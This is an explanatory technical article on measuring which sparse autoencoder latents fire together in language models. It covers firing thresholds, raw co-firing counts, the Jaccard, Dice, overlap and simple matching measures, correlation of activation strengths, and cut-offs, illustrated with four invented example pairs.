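# Measuring which sparse autoencoder latents fire together: counts, Jaccard, phi, pointwise mutual information and conditional probability

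## What does it mean for two latents to fire together?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a neural network that researchers train to rewrite the internal activity of another network, usually a language model, in a form that people can read. SAEs are common in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs. The rewritten form is a long list of entries called latents. Only a few latents are active at any moment, and an active latent often corresponds to something recognisable in the text, such as a topic, a word or a style of writing. Two latents that tend to be active at the same moments may represent related concepts. Researchers look for such pairs by counting, and the pairs they find depend heavily on the statistic they compute from the counts.

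### From activations to latents

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it represents every token as a list of numbers called the activation vector. In Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, this vector has 2,304 entries. Individual entries are hard to interpret. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu et al., 2025) attributes this to superposition: a model probably represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons, and many neurons respond to several unrelated concepts.

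An SAE is an attempt to pull the concepts apart again, and it works in two steps. The encoder multiplies the activation vector x by a learned matrix, adds a learned offset and applies a function σ that sets most of the results to zero:

f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

The result f is much longer than x and consists almost entirely of zeros. Each of its entries is one latent, and the full set of latents is the SAE's dictionary. The decoder then tries to rebuild the original vector from the few entries that are not zero:

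x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Each latent's column in W_dec is a direction in activation space. The reconstruction x̂ is a sum of a few of these directions, each weighted by its latent's activation, plus a constant offset.

A typical loss function is the squared error between x and x̂, plus a penalty λ for every non-zero entry of f. A larger λ gives a sparser vector and a worse reconstruction. Some designs enforce sparsity in the function σ itself. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes two of these: a TopK SAE keeps only the K largest entries, and a JumpReLU SAE sets to zero every entry below a threshold that it learns separately for each latent. The paper also explains the word "latent". Much of the literature says "feature", but that word also refers to the concepts that the language model is supposed to represent, and a learned entry need not match any of those.

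L0 is the average number of latents active on a token. *The Geometry of Concepts* (Li, Michaud and colleagues, 2025) uses an SAE for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B with 16,384 latents and an L0 of 41, so about one latent in 400 is active on an average token. Newer dictionaries are often larger. McDougall and colleagues trained SAEs for the Gemma 3 models with between 16,000 and about a million latents, at L0 values from 10 to 150. On the download page for Google's *Gemma Scope 2*, the developers recommend 64,000 or 256,000 latents and an L0 of 30 to 60 for most purposes.

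Researchers measure which latents are active together partly because a single concept often takes several latents, and latents that have the same function tend to be active at the same time. Li and colleagues grouped latents by how often they were active in the same stretch of text, and found one group that was active mainly on mathematics and computer code. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, linked latents in neighbouring layers whose activations rose and fell together, and obtained sets that stood for a country or for a relation such as "capital city of". When they switched off the set for China and turned up the set for Nigeria, the model answered a question about China's capital with "Abuja". Swaps of a single concept or relation worked in up to 98% of cases, though far less often on some tasks. Other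 researchers use joint activity to study the text more than the model. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, ran internet comments through an SAE and found latents for offensive language active in the same comments as latents for race, gender and religion. Researchers also build graphs from joint activity. *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features* (2026) uses it to map the contents of a textbook, and *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (2026) uses it to arrange latents from general to specific.

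### The two-by-two table

A latent fires on a token when its activation exceeds a threshold that the researcher chooses. This reduces the activation to a yes-or-no variable and discards its strength. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) treats latents this way before sorting them into 814 clusters. The unit of counting here is the single token, although many researchers count over sentences, blocks of text or whole documents instead.

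Take a sample of N tokens. The first latent, i, fires on n_i of them and the second, j, on n_j. They fire together on n_ij tokens, which is their co-firing count. Every token then falls into one of four cells:

| | j fires | j does not fire | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **i fires** | n_ij | n_i − n_ij | n_i |
| **i does not fire** | n_j − n_ij | N − n_i − n_j + n_ij | N − n_i |
| **Total** | n_j | N − n_j | N |

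Li and colleagues write the four cells as m11 (both fire), m10 (only the first), m01 (only the second) and m00 (neither). The co-firing count, each latent's total firing count and N are enough to fill in the whole table. Every statistic computed from the table combines these four numbers, in different ways. Some ignore m00, which matters a lot when that cell holds more than 99% of the tokens.

Dividing a latent's total by N gives its firing rate. Two latents are independent if the second fires at the same rate whether or not the first does. In that case the share of tokens on which both fire is simply the product of the two firing rates, and the number of such tokens is on average

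N × (n_i / N) × (n_j / N) = n_i n_j / N

This is the expected count. It is an average over many imaginary samples, so it can be a fraction even though a real count is always a whole number. An expected count of 0.01 means that the two latents would fire together by chance about once in a hundred samples of the same size.

Ideally, the latents in a dictionary would be independent, but real ones are not entirely so. In *SAE Latent Co-occurrence*, Clarke found clusters of latents that fire together in SAEs for GPT-2 small. One cluster appeared to track the position within a web address. The clusters became fewer and smaller as the dictionaries grew, so Clarke suspects they occur mostly in small SAEs with coarse latents.

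### Four example pairs

Firing rates vary widely within a dictionary. With 41 of 16,384 latents active per token, the average latent fires about 2,500 times in a million tokens, but few latents are near that average. According to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), some fire on nearly all inputs while many rarely fire at all. In a typical SAE, 0.02% to 0.04% of latents fire more than 90% of the time, which would be three to seven latents in a dictionary of 16,384. In the most extreme SAE in the paper's comparison, the share was 10.18%. A useful set of examples therefore has to include both common and rare latents.

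The four pairs below are invented, with round numbers, and each comes from a sample of N = 1,000,000 tokens.

| Pair | n_i | n_j | Both fire | Only i | Only j | Neither | Expected count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A**: two common latents | 100,000 | 100,000 | 10,000 | 90,000 | 90,000 | 810,000 | 10,000 |
| **B**: two rare latents | 100 | 100 | 80 | 20 | 20 | 999,880 | 0.01 |
| **C**: a general and a specific latent | 10,000 | 100 | 100 | 9,900 | 0 | 990,000 | 1 |
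| **D**: two very rare latents | 10 | 10 | 1 | 9 | 9 | 999,981 | 0.0001 |

The latents of pair A fire on 10% of all tokens, right at the threshold above which *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) calls a latent "dense". Deng and colleagues discard any latent that fires on more than 1% of tokens, because such latents fire in unrelated contexts and are hard to interpret. Their rule would remove both latents of pair A and narrowly keep the general latent of pair C.

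Pair A's co-firing count of 10,000 is the largest by a factor of a hundred, but two independent latents with the same firing rates would reach that count on average, so it is no evidence that pair A's latents are linked. The same problem arises when linguists count words. *Unit 4* of a statistics course for linguists (Baroni and Evert, 2010) gives the example of "is to", which occurs 260 times in the Brown corpus, a collection of about a million words of American English. "Is" occurs about 10,000 times there and "to" about 26,000 times, so "is to" would still occur about 260 times if all the words were shuffled into random order.

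The same count could also come from two latents that always fire together. If two other latents each fired 10,000 times, always together, the expected count would be only 100. We need the firing rates to tell the two cases apart. In a real dictionary, ranking by co-firing count mostly brings up the latents that fire on everything. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) notes that these latents "co-activate with everything" and that their co-firing therefore carries no specific information.

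Pair B is the easy case because its two latents are associated, whatever the reason. Each fires only 100 times in the sample, and they fire together 80 times, compared with the 0.01 joint firings expected by chance.

Pair C has a similar count, 100, but a different relation. Its latents might be one for animals and one for sheep. The animal latent fires every time the sheep latent does, and they fire together a hundred times as often as expected. But the sheep latent fires in only 1% of the cases where the animal latent does. The association is strong starting from the sheep latent and weak starting from the animal latent, and a single symmetric number doesn't show this difference.

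The two latents in pair D fired together on one token, where chance would give 0.0001. That ratio of 10,000 is the highest of any pair (pair B's is 8,000), but it depends on a single token. If that token came from a garbled web page, removing the page would remove the association. The association may be real, but it is almost impossible to tell from this sample.

Sorting the pairs by co-firing count gives the order A, C, B, D. Sorting them by the ratio of co-firing count to expected count, using the same tables, reverses the order to D, B, C, A. Neither ranking puts pair B first, though most people would probably choose it as the top pair.

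### How many pairs there are

With four pairs, one can examine each table by hand. A dictionary of n latents has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which is 134,209,536 for 16,384 latents. The dictionary that Jiang and colleagues used has 65,536 latents and so about 2.1 billion pairs, and one with a million latents has about 500 billion. Researchers therefore have to select pairs using a statistic and a cut-off, and any weakness in the statistic affects millions of pairs.

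Nearly all pairs of latents rarely or never fire together. If 41 latents fire on each token, 41 × 40 / 2 = 820 pairs fire together per token, so a million tokens produce roughly 820 million joint firings. That would be about six per pair if they were spread evenly over the 134 million pairs, but in practice most of them involve the common latents. Two latents that each fire 100 times in a million tokens, like those in pair B, have an expected joint count of 0.01 if they are independent, so about 99 in 100 such pairs would never fire together.

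Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, measured which latents fire together in SAEs for GPT-2 small with 24,576 latents per layer. They compared each latent with every latent in the next layer, about 6 billion pairs in total, so their figures are only a rough guide to pairs within one dictionary. Rather than store every activation, about 3 trillion numbers, they processed the text in small batches and kept running totals. The finished tables for four similarity measures still took up about 100 gigabytes. They treated pairs that fired together ten times or fewer as never firing together, since a correlation based on so few cases might be spurious. Between layers 4 and 5, at least 96% of pairs were in this group after 2 million tokens of text, and 86% after 10 million.

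## When does a latent count as firing?

Every count in the two-by-two table depends on the activation threshold above which a latent counts as firing. Raising the threshold lowers n_i, n_j and n_ij, but not in proportion. For example, a token with 41 active latents has 820 pairs that fire together. If a stricter threshold leaves only 20 of those latents active, 190 pairs remain, so the number of firings roughly halves while the number of joint firings falls by more than three quarters.

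### How an SAE sets activations to zero

The SAE's design already determines part of this choice. The encoder multiplies its input by a matrix and adds an offset to get a pre-activation for each latent, then applies the function σ. The common designs differ in which pre-activations σ sets to zero.

A ReLU SAE keeps every positive pre-activation. In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) use a toy model to show that this lets some false positives through, because a latent's pre-activation is low but not always negative when its concept is absent. Training could remove these false positives by lowering the offset, but that would also shrink every genuine activation. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) traces the problem to the ReLU threshold, which determines whether the latent fires and is also the zero point from which its strength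 is measured. In the paper's example, a threshold of 0 gives the best strengths but makes the latent fire half the time when its concept is absent. A threshold of 1 removes most of these false firings but distorts the strengths.

In JumpReLU, the learned threshold θ_i determines only whether latent i fires, and a pre-activation above it passes through unchanged. Rajamanoharan and colleagues derive that training pushes θ_i to the point where dropping the latent's weakest firings would increase the reconstruction error by as much as it would reduce the sparsity penalty, which is weighted by λ. So a JumpReLU latent fires where it improves the reconstruction by enough to outweigh the penalty, which may not be everywhere its concept occurs.

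TopK keeps only the K strongest latents on each token, so whether a latent fires depends on how strongly the others activate. An activation of 5 may be enough on one token and too little on the next. The same number of latents, K, also fires on every token, even an uninformative one. Some of those latents may be very weak, but every pair of active latents still adds one to a co-firing count.

*BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) relaxed the limit of K active latents per token to an average of K across a batch. For a batch of n tokens, BatchTopK keeps the n × K largest activations, however they are distributed among the tokens. In the paper's GPT-2 small SAE, some tokens had a single active latent and others had more than 80.

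A drawback of BatchTopK is that whether a latent fires depends on the other tokens in the batch. Suppose K is 2 and a batch has two tokens, so BatchTopK keeps four activations. Token 1 has activations of 9, 5 and 3, and token 2 has 4, 2 and 1. The four largest are 9, 5, 4 and 3, so the latent at 3 fires. Now put token 1 in a batch with a token whose activations are 8, 7 and 6. The four largest are 9, 8, 7 and 6, so the latents at 5 and 3 no longer fire on token 1, although token 1 is unchanged. In large batches of well-mixed text the cut-off moves much less than this, but a latent whose activation is often near the cut-off can still switch on or off. The shifting cut-off can also create associations between latents, because a batch with a low cut-off switches on many weak latents at once.

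Bussmann and colleagues therefore use a fixed threshold after training. They take the smallest activation that survives in each batch, average these values across batches, and apply the result to all latents and tokens. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a threshold estimated from training statistics in the same way, and the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes switching to a single global threshold as the standard inference step for BatchTopK.

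A TopK SAE can also run with a fixed threshold in place of TopK. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) reports that this does no harm as long as fewer latents are active on average than in training. When more were active, the fixed threshold did worse than TopK.

### The rules in use

The simplest rule counts any value above zero as a firing. Bussmann and colleagues use this rule, as does *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark that scores latents against known synthetic concepts. It adds no new parameter. In JumpReLU and TopK SAEs, a value above zero has already passed a threshold or ranked among the top k. The rule needs care when an SAE allows negative activations. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) counts any non-zero value, then repeats the comparison with only positive values and with only negative values, because the same latent can have a different set of firings in each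 case.

A drawback of counting any value above zero is that the weakest activation that counts as firing varies between SAEs. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) found much higher thresholds in BatchTopK SAEs than in JumpReLU SAEs. As L0 rose, the threshold fell in BatchTopK SAEs, as one would expect, but rose in JumpReLU SAEs. Two studies that both use the above-zero rule may therefore be counting activations of quite different strength. Researchers also have to make more choices themselves when an SAE has no learned threshold. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026), which separates latents that are off from latents that are suppressed, used the learned threshold to set a scale for JumpReLU SAEs. For the other designs, the researchers chose a tolerance that they call pragmatic.

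The next option is a fixed cutoff above zero. Li and colleagues counted a latent in Gemma 2 2B as firing when its activation was above 1. Their SAE comes from Gemma Scope, Google's public collection of JumpReLU SAEs, so the cutoff only removes the weakest firings of latents whose learned threshold is below 1. Removing them matters more in this study than it would in a token-by-token count, because they counted two latents as co-firing if both fired anywhere in the same block of 256 tokens. A latent that fired weakly on one token in a thousand, at random, would appear in about 23% of such blocks.

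A single fixed threshold suits a dictionary only if its latents have similar activation scales. Balcells and colleagues found that the maximum activation, measured over 17.5 million tokens, varied widely between latents in their GPT-2 small SAEs. One latent might never reach a fixed threshold that another almost always exceeds. They therefore divided each activation by the latent's own maximum and counted the latent as firing at 20% or more. A latent with a maximum of 50 then fires at activations of 10 or more, and one with a maximum of 4 fires at 0.8 or more.

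This rule is fragile because the maximum depends on a single token. Suppose a latent normally peaks at 10, so its cut-off is 2. If one garbled token pushes it to 60, the cut-off rises to 12 and none of its ordinary activations count as firing. Even with clean text, a longer sample can raise the maximum but never lower it, so the latent tends to fire less often as more text is used to set the cut-off. A high percentile of the non-zero activations would be more stable than the maximum.

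### Equal-error-rate calibration

Levinson (2026), in *MetaSAEs*, sets a separate threshold for each latent without using its maximum. The aim was to count joint firings in BatchTopK SAEs, where the batch problem would otherwise make the counts impossible to reproduce. The procedure, which Levinson calls equal-error-rate calibration, works like this for a single latent:

1. Run 5 million tokens through the SAE with ordinary BatchTopK and count the latent's firings. Say there are 2,000.
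2. Take the latent's pre-activations on the same tokens, before BatchTopK sets any of them to zero.
3. Choose the threshold θ_i so that the pre-activation exceeds it on as close to 2,000 tokens as possible. In effect, θ_i lies between the 2,000th and the 2,001st largest value.
4. From then on, count the latent as firing on a token if its pre-activation exceeds θ_i, whatever else is in the batch.

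The name comes from the two errors that a fixed threshold can make when BatchTopK is the reference. It can add a firing that BatchTopK left out, or drop one that BatchTopK had. If both rules give 2,000 firings and agree on 1,950 of them, the fixed threshold has dropped 50 and added 50. Equal totals always make the two errors equal in number. (In biometrics, "equal error rate" normally means equal shares, which is a different condition. Here 50 is 2.5% of the firings but only 0.001% of the tokens on which the latent was silent.)

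With the thresholds fixed, Levinson counted joint firings over 35 million fresh tokens for 20,480 latents in GPT-2 large. The calibration keeps each latent's firing rate close to what it was under BatchTopK, so the expected counts barely change. The joint counts may still change, because the 50 added tokens may be ones on which some other latent fires. Rare latents are harder to calibrate. A latent that fires ten times in a million tokens, like those in pair D, fires only about 50 times in the calibration sample, and its threshold depends on the gap between two neighbouring values.

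This method keeps the SAE's sparsity, so a latent that fires too often under BatchTopK will also fire too often under the calibrated threshold. The method is reproducible, but it does not show whether the weakest firings mean anything.

### What a higher threshold does to a pair

The Jaccard index is the number of tokens on which both latents fire, divided by the number on which at least one does. In pair B, both latents fire on 80 tokens and each fires alone on 20, so the index is 80/120, or 0.67. Suppose those counts treated any activation above zero as firing, and the researcher now raises the threshold to 1.

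The result depends on where the weak activations are. In one version of the pair, many are on the 80 joint tokens. Both latents stay above 1 on 40 of these tokens, only the first does on 15, only the second does on another 15, and neither does on 10. Each latent also keeps 10 of its 20 solo firings. In another version, most of the weak activations are solo firings, and each latent keeps only 2 of its 20. Both latents stay above 1 on 70 of the joint tokens, and neither does on the other 10.

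| Threshold and version of pair B | Both fire | Only i | Only j | Jaccard index | Co-firing count ÷ expected count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0, either version | 80 | 20 | 20 | 0.67 | 8,000 |
| Above 1, weak joint firings | 40 | 25 | 25 | 0.44 | about 9,500 |
| Above 1, weak solo firings | 70 | 2 | 2 | 0.95 | about 13,500 |

The same threshold, applied to the same starting counts, can raise or lower the Jaccard index. In the version with weak joint firings, some co-firings become solo firings, which lowers the joint count and raises the solo count. The ratio of co-firing count to expected count rises in both versions, because the latents fire less often and would therefore co-fire less often by chance. A researcher who raises the threshold could report a weaker or a stronger association, depending on the statistic.

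### What weak activations may be

Whether to remove weak firings depends on whether they are noise, like the false positives in the toy model of Rajamanoharan and colleagues. If they are, a higher threshold makes the counts more accurate.

Weak activations may also be part of what the latent represents. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) tested this with an intruder task, in which a judge sees several texts that activate a latent and one that does not, and has to find the odd one out. Human judges were right 78% of the time on average when the texts came from the strongest tenth of activations. Accuracy was lower for weak activations but still well above chance, and it stayed above 75% for the most interpretable latents. In a second test, the intruder was a text that activated the same latent at a different strength. Judges did little better than chance when the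 two strengths were close and better when they were far apart, but never as well as with an intruder that did not activate the latent. Weak activations thus seem more similar to strong ones than to no activation, but not quite the same.

Part of the difference may come from a latent's second meaning. One of Levinson's latents in Gemma 2 9B fires on "cookies" in the context of web privacy and data tracking and, according to a language model's description, more weakly on mentions of food. At a low threshold, this latent could co-fire with latents for recipes and baking, but at a high one it probably wouldn't. Both results are valid, since the low threshold includes everything the latent responds to and the high one keeps only its main sense.

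Some information may lie below the SAE's own threshold. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* tested whether certain frequently firing latents track a token's position in a sentence or paragraph. It used the raw projection of the activation vector onto each latent's direction instead of the JumpReLU output, on the hypothesis that the direction carries the position whether or not the value exceeds the threshold. No counting rule applied to the SAE's output can recover this information, because the JumpReLU sets values below the threshold to zero.

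A sample of the weak joint firings is worth reading before choosing a threshold. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a sampling scheme that would suit this. It gives a language model describing a latent up to ten of that latent's strongest examples and five from each quartile of its non-zero activations.

### Using the strengths

A researcher can also skip the yes-or-no step and correlate the activation strengths directly. Write x_t and y_t for the strengths of the two latents on token t, and x̄ and ȳ for their averages over the sample. The Pearson correlation is

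r = Σ (x_t − x̄)(y_t − ȳ) / √( Σ (x_t − x̄)² · Σ (y_t − ȳ)² )

Pearson correlation runs from −1 to 1. Balcells and colleagues used it alongside three measures computed on binarised firing. They describe it as measuring the strength of the best linear relationship, whereas the Jaccard index measures the overlap between firing patterns.

The correlation r uses the activation strengths, which counting discards. If two latents fire on exactly the same 100 tokens in a million, their Jaccard index is 1 whatever the strengths are. If one latent is always twice as strong as the other, r is also 1. But if each latent has a strength of 1 on half of those tokens and 9 on the other half, and the two patterns are unrelated, r is about 0.61. The correlation also gives weak firings little weight without any cut-off, because a token where both activations are 0.1 adds 0.01 to the sum of products, while a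 token where both are 10 adds 100.

That weighting can make r misleading when a few activations are very large. Suppose two latents each fire alone on 100 tokens with a strength of 1, and fire together on one token. Their Jaccard index is 1/201, or about 0.005. If both have a strength of 10 on the shared token, r is about 0.5, and if both have a strength of 100, r is about 0.99.

Such large values are plausible. Levinson found that activation vectors at layer 20 of GPT-2 large had a mean length of 133 and a standard deviation of 225, which indicates that a few vectors are extremely long. A pre-activation grows with the length of the vector, so several unrelated latents could be very strong at once on a token with an extremely long vector.

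Replacing the strengths with their ranks would limit the damage, since the largest value then counts only as the highest rank. The position study of dense latents did this by using Spearman's rank correlation on raw projections, which differ from token to token. Ranks suit rare latents less well. A latent that fires 100 times in a million tokens has 999,900 strengths tied at zero, so its ranks show little more than whether it fired. For such latents, a simpler safeguard is to recompute r without the few tokens that contribute most to the sum of products, and to distrust any pair whose correlation drops sharply.

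## What do raw counts and overlap measures such as the Jaccard index show?

Once every latent has a threshold, a sample of text becomes a large table of zeros and ones. Call this table F. It has a row for each token and a column for each latent, with a 1 wherever the latent fires on the token. Multiplying the transpose of F by F gives every co-firing count at once:

C = FᵀF, so C_ij = Σ_t F_ti F_tj

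The product F_ti F_tj is 1 only when both latents fire on token t, so summing it over tokens gives the co-firing count n_ij. Each diagonal entry, where i and j are the same latent, is n_i. A token with 41 active latents adds 41 to the diagonal and 1,640 to the rest of the matrix, because each of its 820 pairs appears twice. The matrix for a long text is the sum of the matrices for its parts, so researchers can count in small batches.

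Rows can also be whole texts instead of tokens. In *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on embeddings, which are single vectors that a model produces for a whole text. Each row was one of more than 420,000 abstracts of astronomy and computer science papers. They also computed a second matrix, with activation strengths in place of the ones. When they sorted the latents into families, the count matrix showed mostly empty blocks, because a general "parent" latent fired together with each of its more specific "children" but the children rarely fired with each other. Firing rates alone would produce some of this pattern, since a parent fires on more abstracts than its children and so fires together with every other latent more often.

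### What dense latents do to a ranking

Two latents can't fire together more often than the rarer one fires. Pair A, with 10,000 joint firings, therefore ranks by count above every pair that includes a latent with fewer than 10,000 firings, however closely linked the two are. In the dictionary that Li and colleagues used, the average latent fires about 2,500 times in a million tokens, so at most a quarter of the latents fire often enough to be in a pair that matches pair A's count.

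The same thing happens when a researcher ranks the partners of a single latent. The sheep latent of pair C fires on 100 tokens. Suppose a wool latent also fires on 100 tokens and shares 40 of them with the sheep latent. Any latent that fires on half of all tokens would share about 50 tokens with the sheep latent by chance, so it would rank above the wool latent.

*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* reports that some latents fire on up to 50% of tokens and that dense latents "co-occur extremely frequently". In Gemma 2 2B, some dense latents fire on most nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, and others fire depending on position in a sentence or paragraph. A list of latent pairs sorted by raw count would therefore begin with ones such as "content word" and "early in the paragraph", from which the reader would learn little about topics.

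More training is unlikely to remove dense latents. The researchers deleted the directions of the dense latents from the model's activations and trained a new SAE on what was left, and it learned almost no dense latents. When they instead deleted an equal number of ordinary directions, the new SAE still learned many. They conclude that dense latents reflect something in the model itself. The share of dense latents was stable through the middle layers of Gemma 2 2B and rose in the last two, where raw counts should be least useful.

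Raw counts can also hide a negative association between dense latents. Many dense latents come in pairs whose directions are almost opposite, so an activation vector that strongly activates one should leave the other inactive. If each latent fired on 30% of a million tokens, two independent latents would co-fire on about 90,000 tokens, while an opposite pair might hardly ever co-fire. A ranking by count would put this strongly negatively associated pair at the bottom, among millions of pairs of rare latents that would seldom co-fire even if they were independent.

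One remedy is to remove unwanted latents before counting, as *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features* does to keep the rest of the dictionary out of its graph. A filter on firing rate helps only partly, because a latent just below the limit still tends to have higher counts than a rare one. The other remedy is to divide each count by a quantity that grows with the firing rates of the two latents.

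### Four ways to measure overlap

Li and colleagues review four such measures, all of which they compute from the co-firing counts:

- Jaccard index, as above: J = n_ij / (n_i + n_j − n_ij).
- Dice score: 2 n_ij / (n_i + n_j), the joint firings divided by the average of the two firing counts.
- Overlap coefficient: n_ij / min(n_i, n_j), the share of the rarer latent's firings on which the other also fires.
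- Simple matching coefficient: (m11 + m00) / N, the share of all tokens on which the two latents agree, either because both fire or because neither does.

The first three ignore the "neither" cell, m00. Each runs from 0, when the latents never fire together, to 1. For the four example pairs they give:

| Pair | Co-firing count | Jaccard | Dice | Overlap | Simple matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
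| **A**: two common latents | 10,000 | 0.053 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.82 |
| **B**: two rare latents | 80 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.99996 |
| **C**: a general and a specific latent | 100 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.990 |
| **D**: two very rare latents | 1 | 0.053 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.99998 |

Jaccard and Dice rank pair B first, unlike the raw count and the ratio to the expected count. The overlap coefficient ranks pair C first, and simple matching ranks pair D first, whose latents fire together only once.

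Simple matching fails because almost every token falls in the cell where neither latent fires. Two latents can disagree on at most n_i + n_j tokens, so the coefficient is at least 1 − (n_i + n_j)/N. Two latents that each fire 2,500 times in a million tokens score at least 0.995, even if they never fire together. Two that each fire ten times and never together score 0.99998, which matches pair D's score to five decimal places and is higher than pair B's. In effect, the coefficient ranks pairs by how rare their latents are. It works better for traits present about half the time, where a shared absence carries as much information as a shared presence.

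### Why Jaccard and Dice agree

The Dice column differs from the Jaccard column, but the two always put pairs in the same order. Write c for the co-firing count and s for n_i + n_j. Then J = c/(s − c), and adding 1 gives 1 + J = s/(s − c). Dividing twice the first by the second leaves

2J / (1 + J) = 2c / s

which is the Dice score. The left side also equals 2 − 2/(1 + J), which rises whenever J rises. A pair with a higher Jaccard index therefore always has a higher Dice score, and pairs that tie on one tie on the other.

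A researcher who only needs a ranked list can use either Jaccard or Dice, but the cut-offs differ. A Jaccard cut-off of 0.1 keeps the same pairs as a Dice cut-off of 0.18, and 0.5 corresponds to 0.67. The two measures can also give different results in methods that use the size of the scores, such as spectral clustering, which Li and colleagues used to group latents from a table of pairwise similarities.

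### Nested latents

In pair C, the animal latent fires every time the sheep latent does, yet the Jaccard index is 0.01, the lowest of the four. No other count of joint firings could have made it higher. Suppose that n_i is the smaller of the two firing counts. The latents can fire together at most n_i times, and at least one of them fires on at least n_j tokens, so

J ≤ n_i / n_j

The Jaccard index of two latents can't exceed the ratio of the smaller firing rate to the larger. For pair C that ratio is 100/10,000, or 0.01, and the pair reaches it. If the general latent fired on 10% of tokens, a sheep latent nested in it could score at most 0.001. A low Jaccard index can therefore mean that two latents rarely fire together, or that they fire together as often as their firing rates allow but one is much more common.

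The limit matters less when the specific latent accounts for a large share of the general one's firings. If one latent fired equally often on all seven days of the week and another fired only on Fridays, their Jaccard index would be 1/7, or about 0.14. A cut-off of 0.1 would keep this pair and drop the sheep and animal pair.

The overlap coefficient has no such limit and gives any fully nested pair a score of 1, but dense latents again score high with unrelated latents. For two independent latents, the expected count divided by the smaller firing count is the firing rate of the more common latent. A latent that fires on half of all tokens therefore has an overlap of about 0.5 with every unrelated latent in the dictionary. Pair A's overlap of 0.10 is also what chance predicts. Very rare latents can get high scores from very little data. A latent that fires once in the whole sample, on a token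 with 40 other active latents, has an overlap of 1 with all 40.

### No baseline for chance

Pairs A and D have the same Jaccard index, 1/19, although pair A's latents fire together exactly as often as independent latents would and pair D's do so 10,000 times as often. The index has no fixed value that stands for "no association". For two independent latents with firing rates p and q, it is on average about

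pq / (p + q − pq)

which depends on the firing rates. If both latents fire on 50% of tokens, this comes to 0.33. At 10% each it is 0.053, and at 0.01% each it is 0.00005. Comparing each example pair with its own chance level gives a very different picture from the index alone:

| Pair | Jaccard | Jaccard expected by chance | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0.053 | 0.053 | 1 |
| **B** | 0.67 | 0.00005 | about 13,000 |
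| **C** | 0.01 | 0.0001 | about 100 |
| **D** | 0.053 | 0.000005 | about 10,500 |

The Jaccard index ranks pair A above pair C, even though the latents in pair A are unrelated and one latent in pair C is a special case of the other. With a fixed cut-off of 0.1, any two independent latents that each fire on more than about 18% of tokens would also count as associated. The phi coefficient and PMI avoid this by comparing the co-firing count with the count expected if the latents were independent.

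The Jaccard index's lack of a chance baseline matters much less for rare latents. If two latents each fire on fewer than 1% of tokens, the index expected by chance is below about 0.005, so an index of 0.2 can't come from their firing rates alone. The Jaccard index is therefore reasonable for finding nearly interchangeable latents, provided that a researcher has removed the dense ones and has enough firings to count.

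### How one study set its cut-off

In *Compositionality and Ambiguity* (December 2024), Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom found clusters in GPT-2 small using a graph in which the Jaccard index set the strength of each edge. They counted how often latents fired on the same token, in SAEs with 768 to 49,152 latents for GPT-2 small and in Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma 2 2B. For GPT-2 small, they counted only activations above 1.5, to reduce noise.

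They normalised the counts because a few latents fired on very many tokens, which made raw counts hard to compare. They also wanted to give less weight to pairs in which one latent fires wherever the other does. Low scores for these nested pairs suited their purpose, but are a drawback for anyone looking for hierarchies.

Normalising alone did not make the graph readable, because a great many weak edges remained and some latents had edges to very many others. The latents with the most edges had directions close to GPT-2's position embeddings, the vectors that encode where a token stands in the text, so they probably track position. A latent that is active almost everywhere will fire with nearly every other latent at least once, and dividing by the union weakens those edges but does not remove them.

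Clarke and colleagues then removed all edges below a cut-off, which they chose by binary search so that the largest connected group had at most 200 latents. For example, if a cut-off Jaccard index of 0.5 gave a largest group of 12 latents, the next cut-off would be 0.25. If that gave a largest group of 3,000, the next would be 0.375. Binary search works here because raising the cut-off can only remove edges, so the largest group can't grow. Most latents ended up with no edges.

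The limit of 200 keeps the groups small enough to study, but it has no connection to chance. It also makes the cut-off for the whole dictionary depend on its most tightly connected group. This caused trouble in Gemma 2 2B, where many latents fired together on the special marker that opens a text. The search had to settle on a very high cut-off before the groups became small enough. The researchers therefore left such markers out of the counts for Gemma. (For GPT-2 small, the marker was already absent from the SAEs' training data.)

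This can make the search lose unrelated pairs, as an invented example shows. Suppose a million tokens include 1,000 opening markers, and 300 latents each fire on all the markers and on 200 other tokens that none of the other 299 fire on. Any two of these latents have a Jaccard index of 1,000/1,400, or 0.71. They form a group of 300, so the search must raise the cut-off above 0.71 to break it up. That also removes pair B, which has an index of 0.67 and nothing to do with the markers.

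Other researchers limit the influence of a single cut-off. Balcells and colleagues searched for communities in their full graph and applied a similarity threshold only when drawing it. *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs* keeps the strongest neighbours of each latent, so a dense group in one part of the graph doesn't affect the rest. But a latent with no real associations may keep its strongest accidental ones.

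Besides using a cut-off, Clarke and colleagues supported their finding that clusters shrink as dictionaries grow by comparing co-firing counts directly with those expected of independent latents. Many pairs fired together less often than expected. Some fired together more often, and these became less common in larger SAEs.

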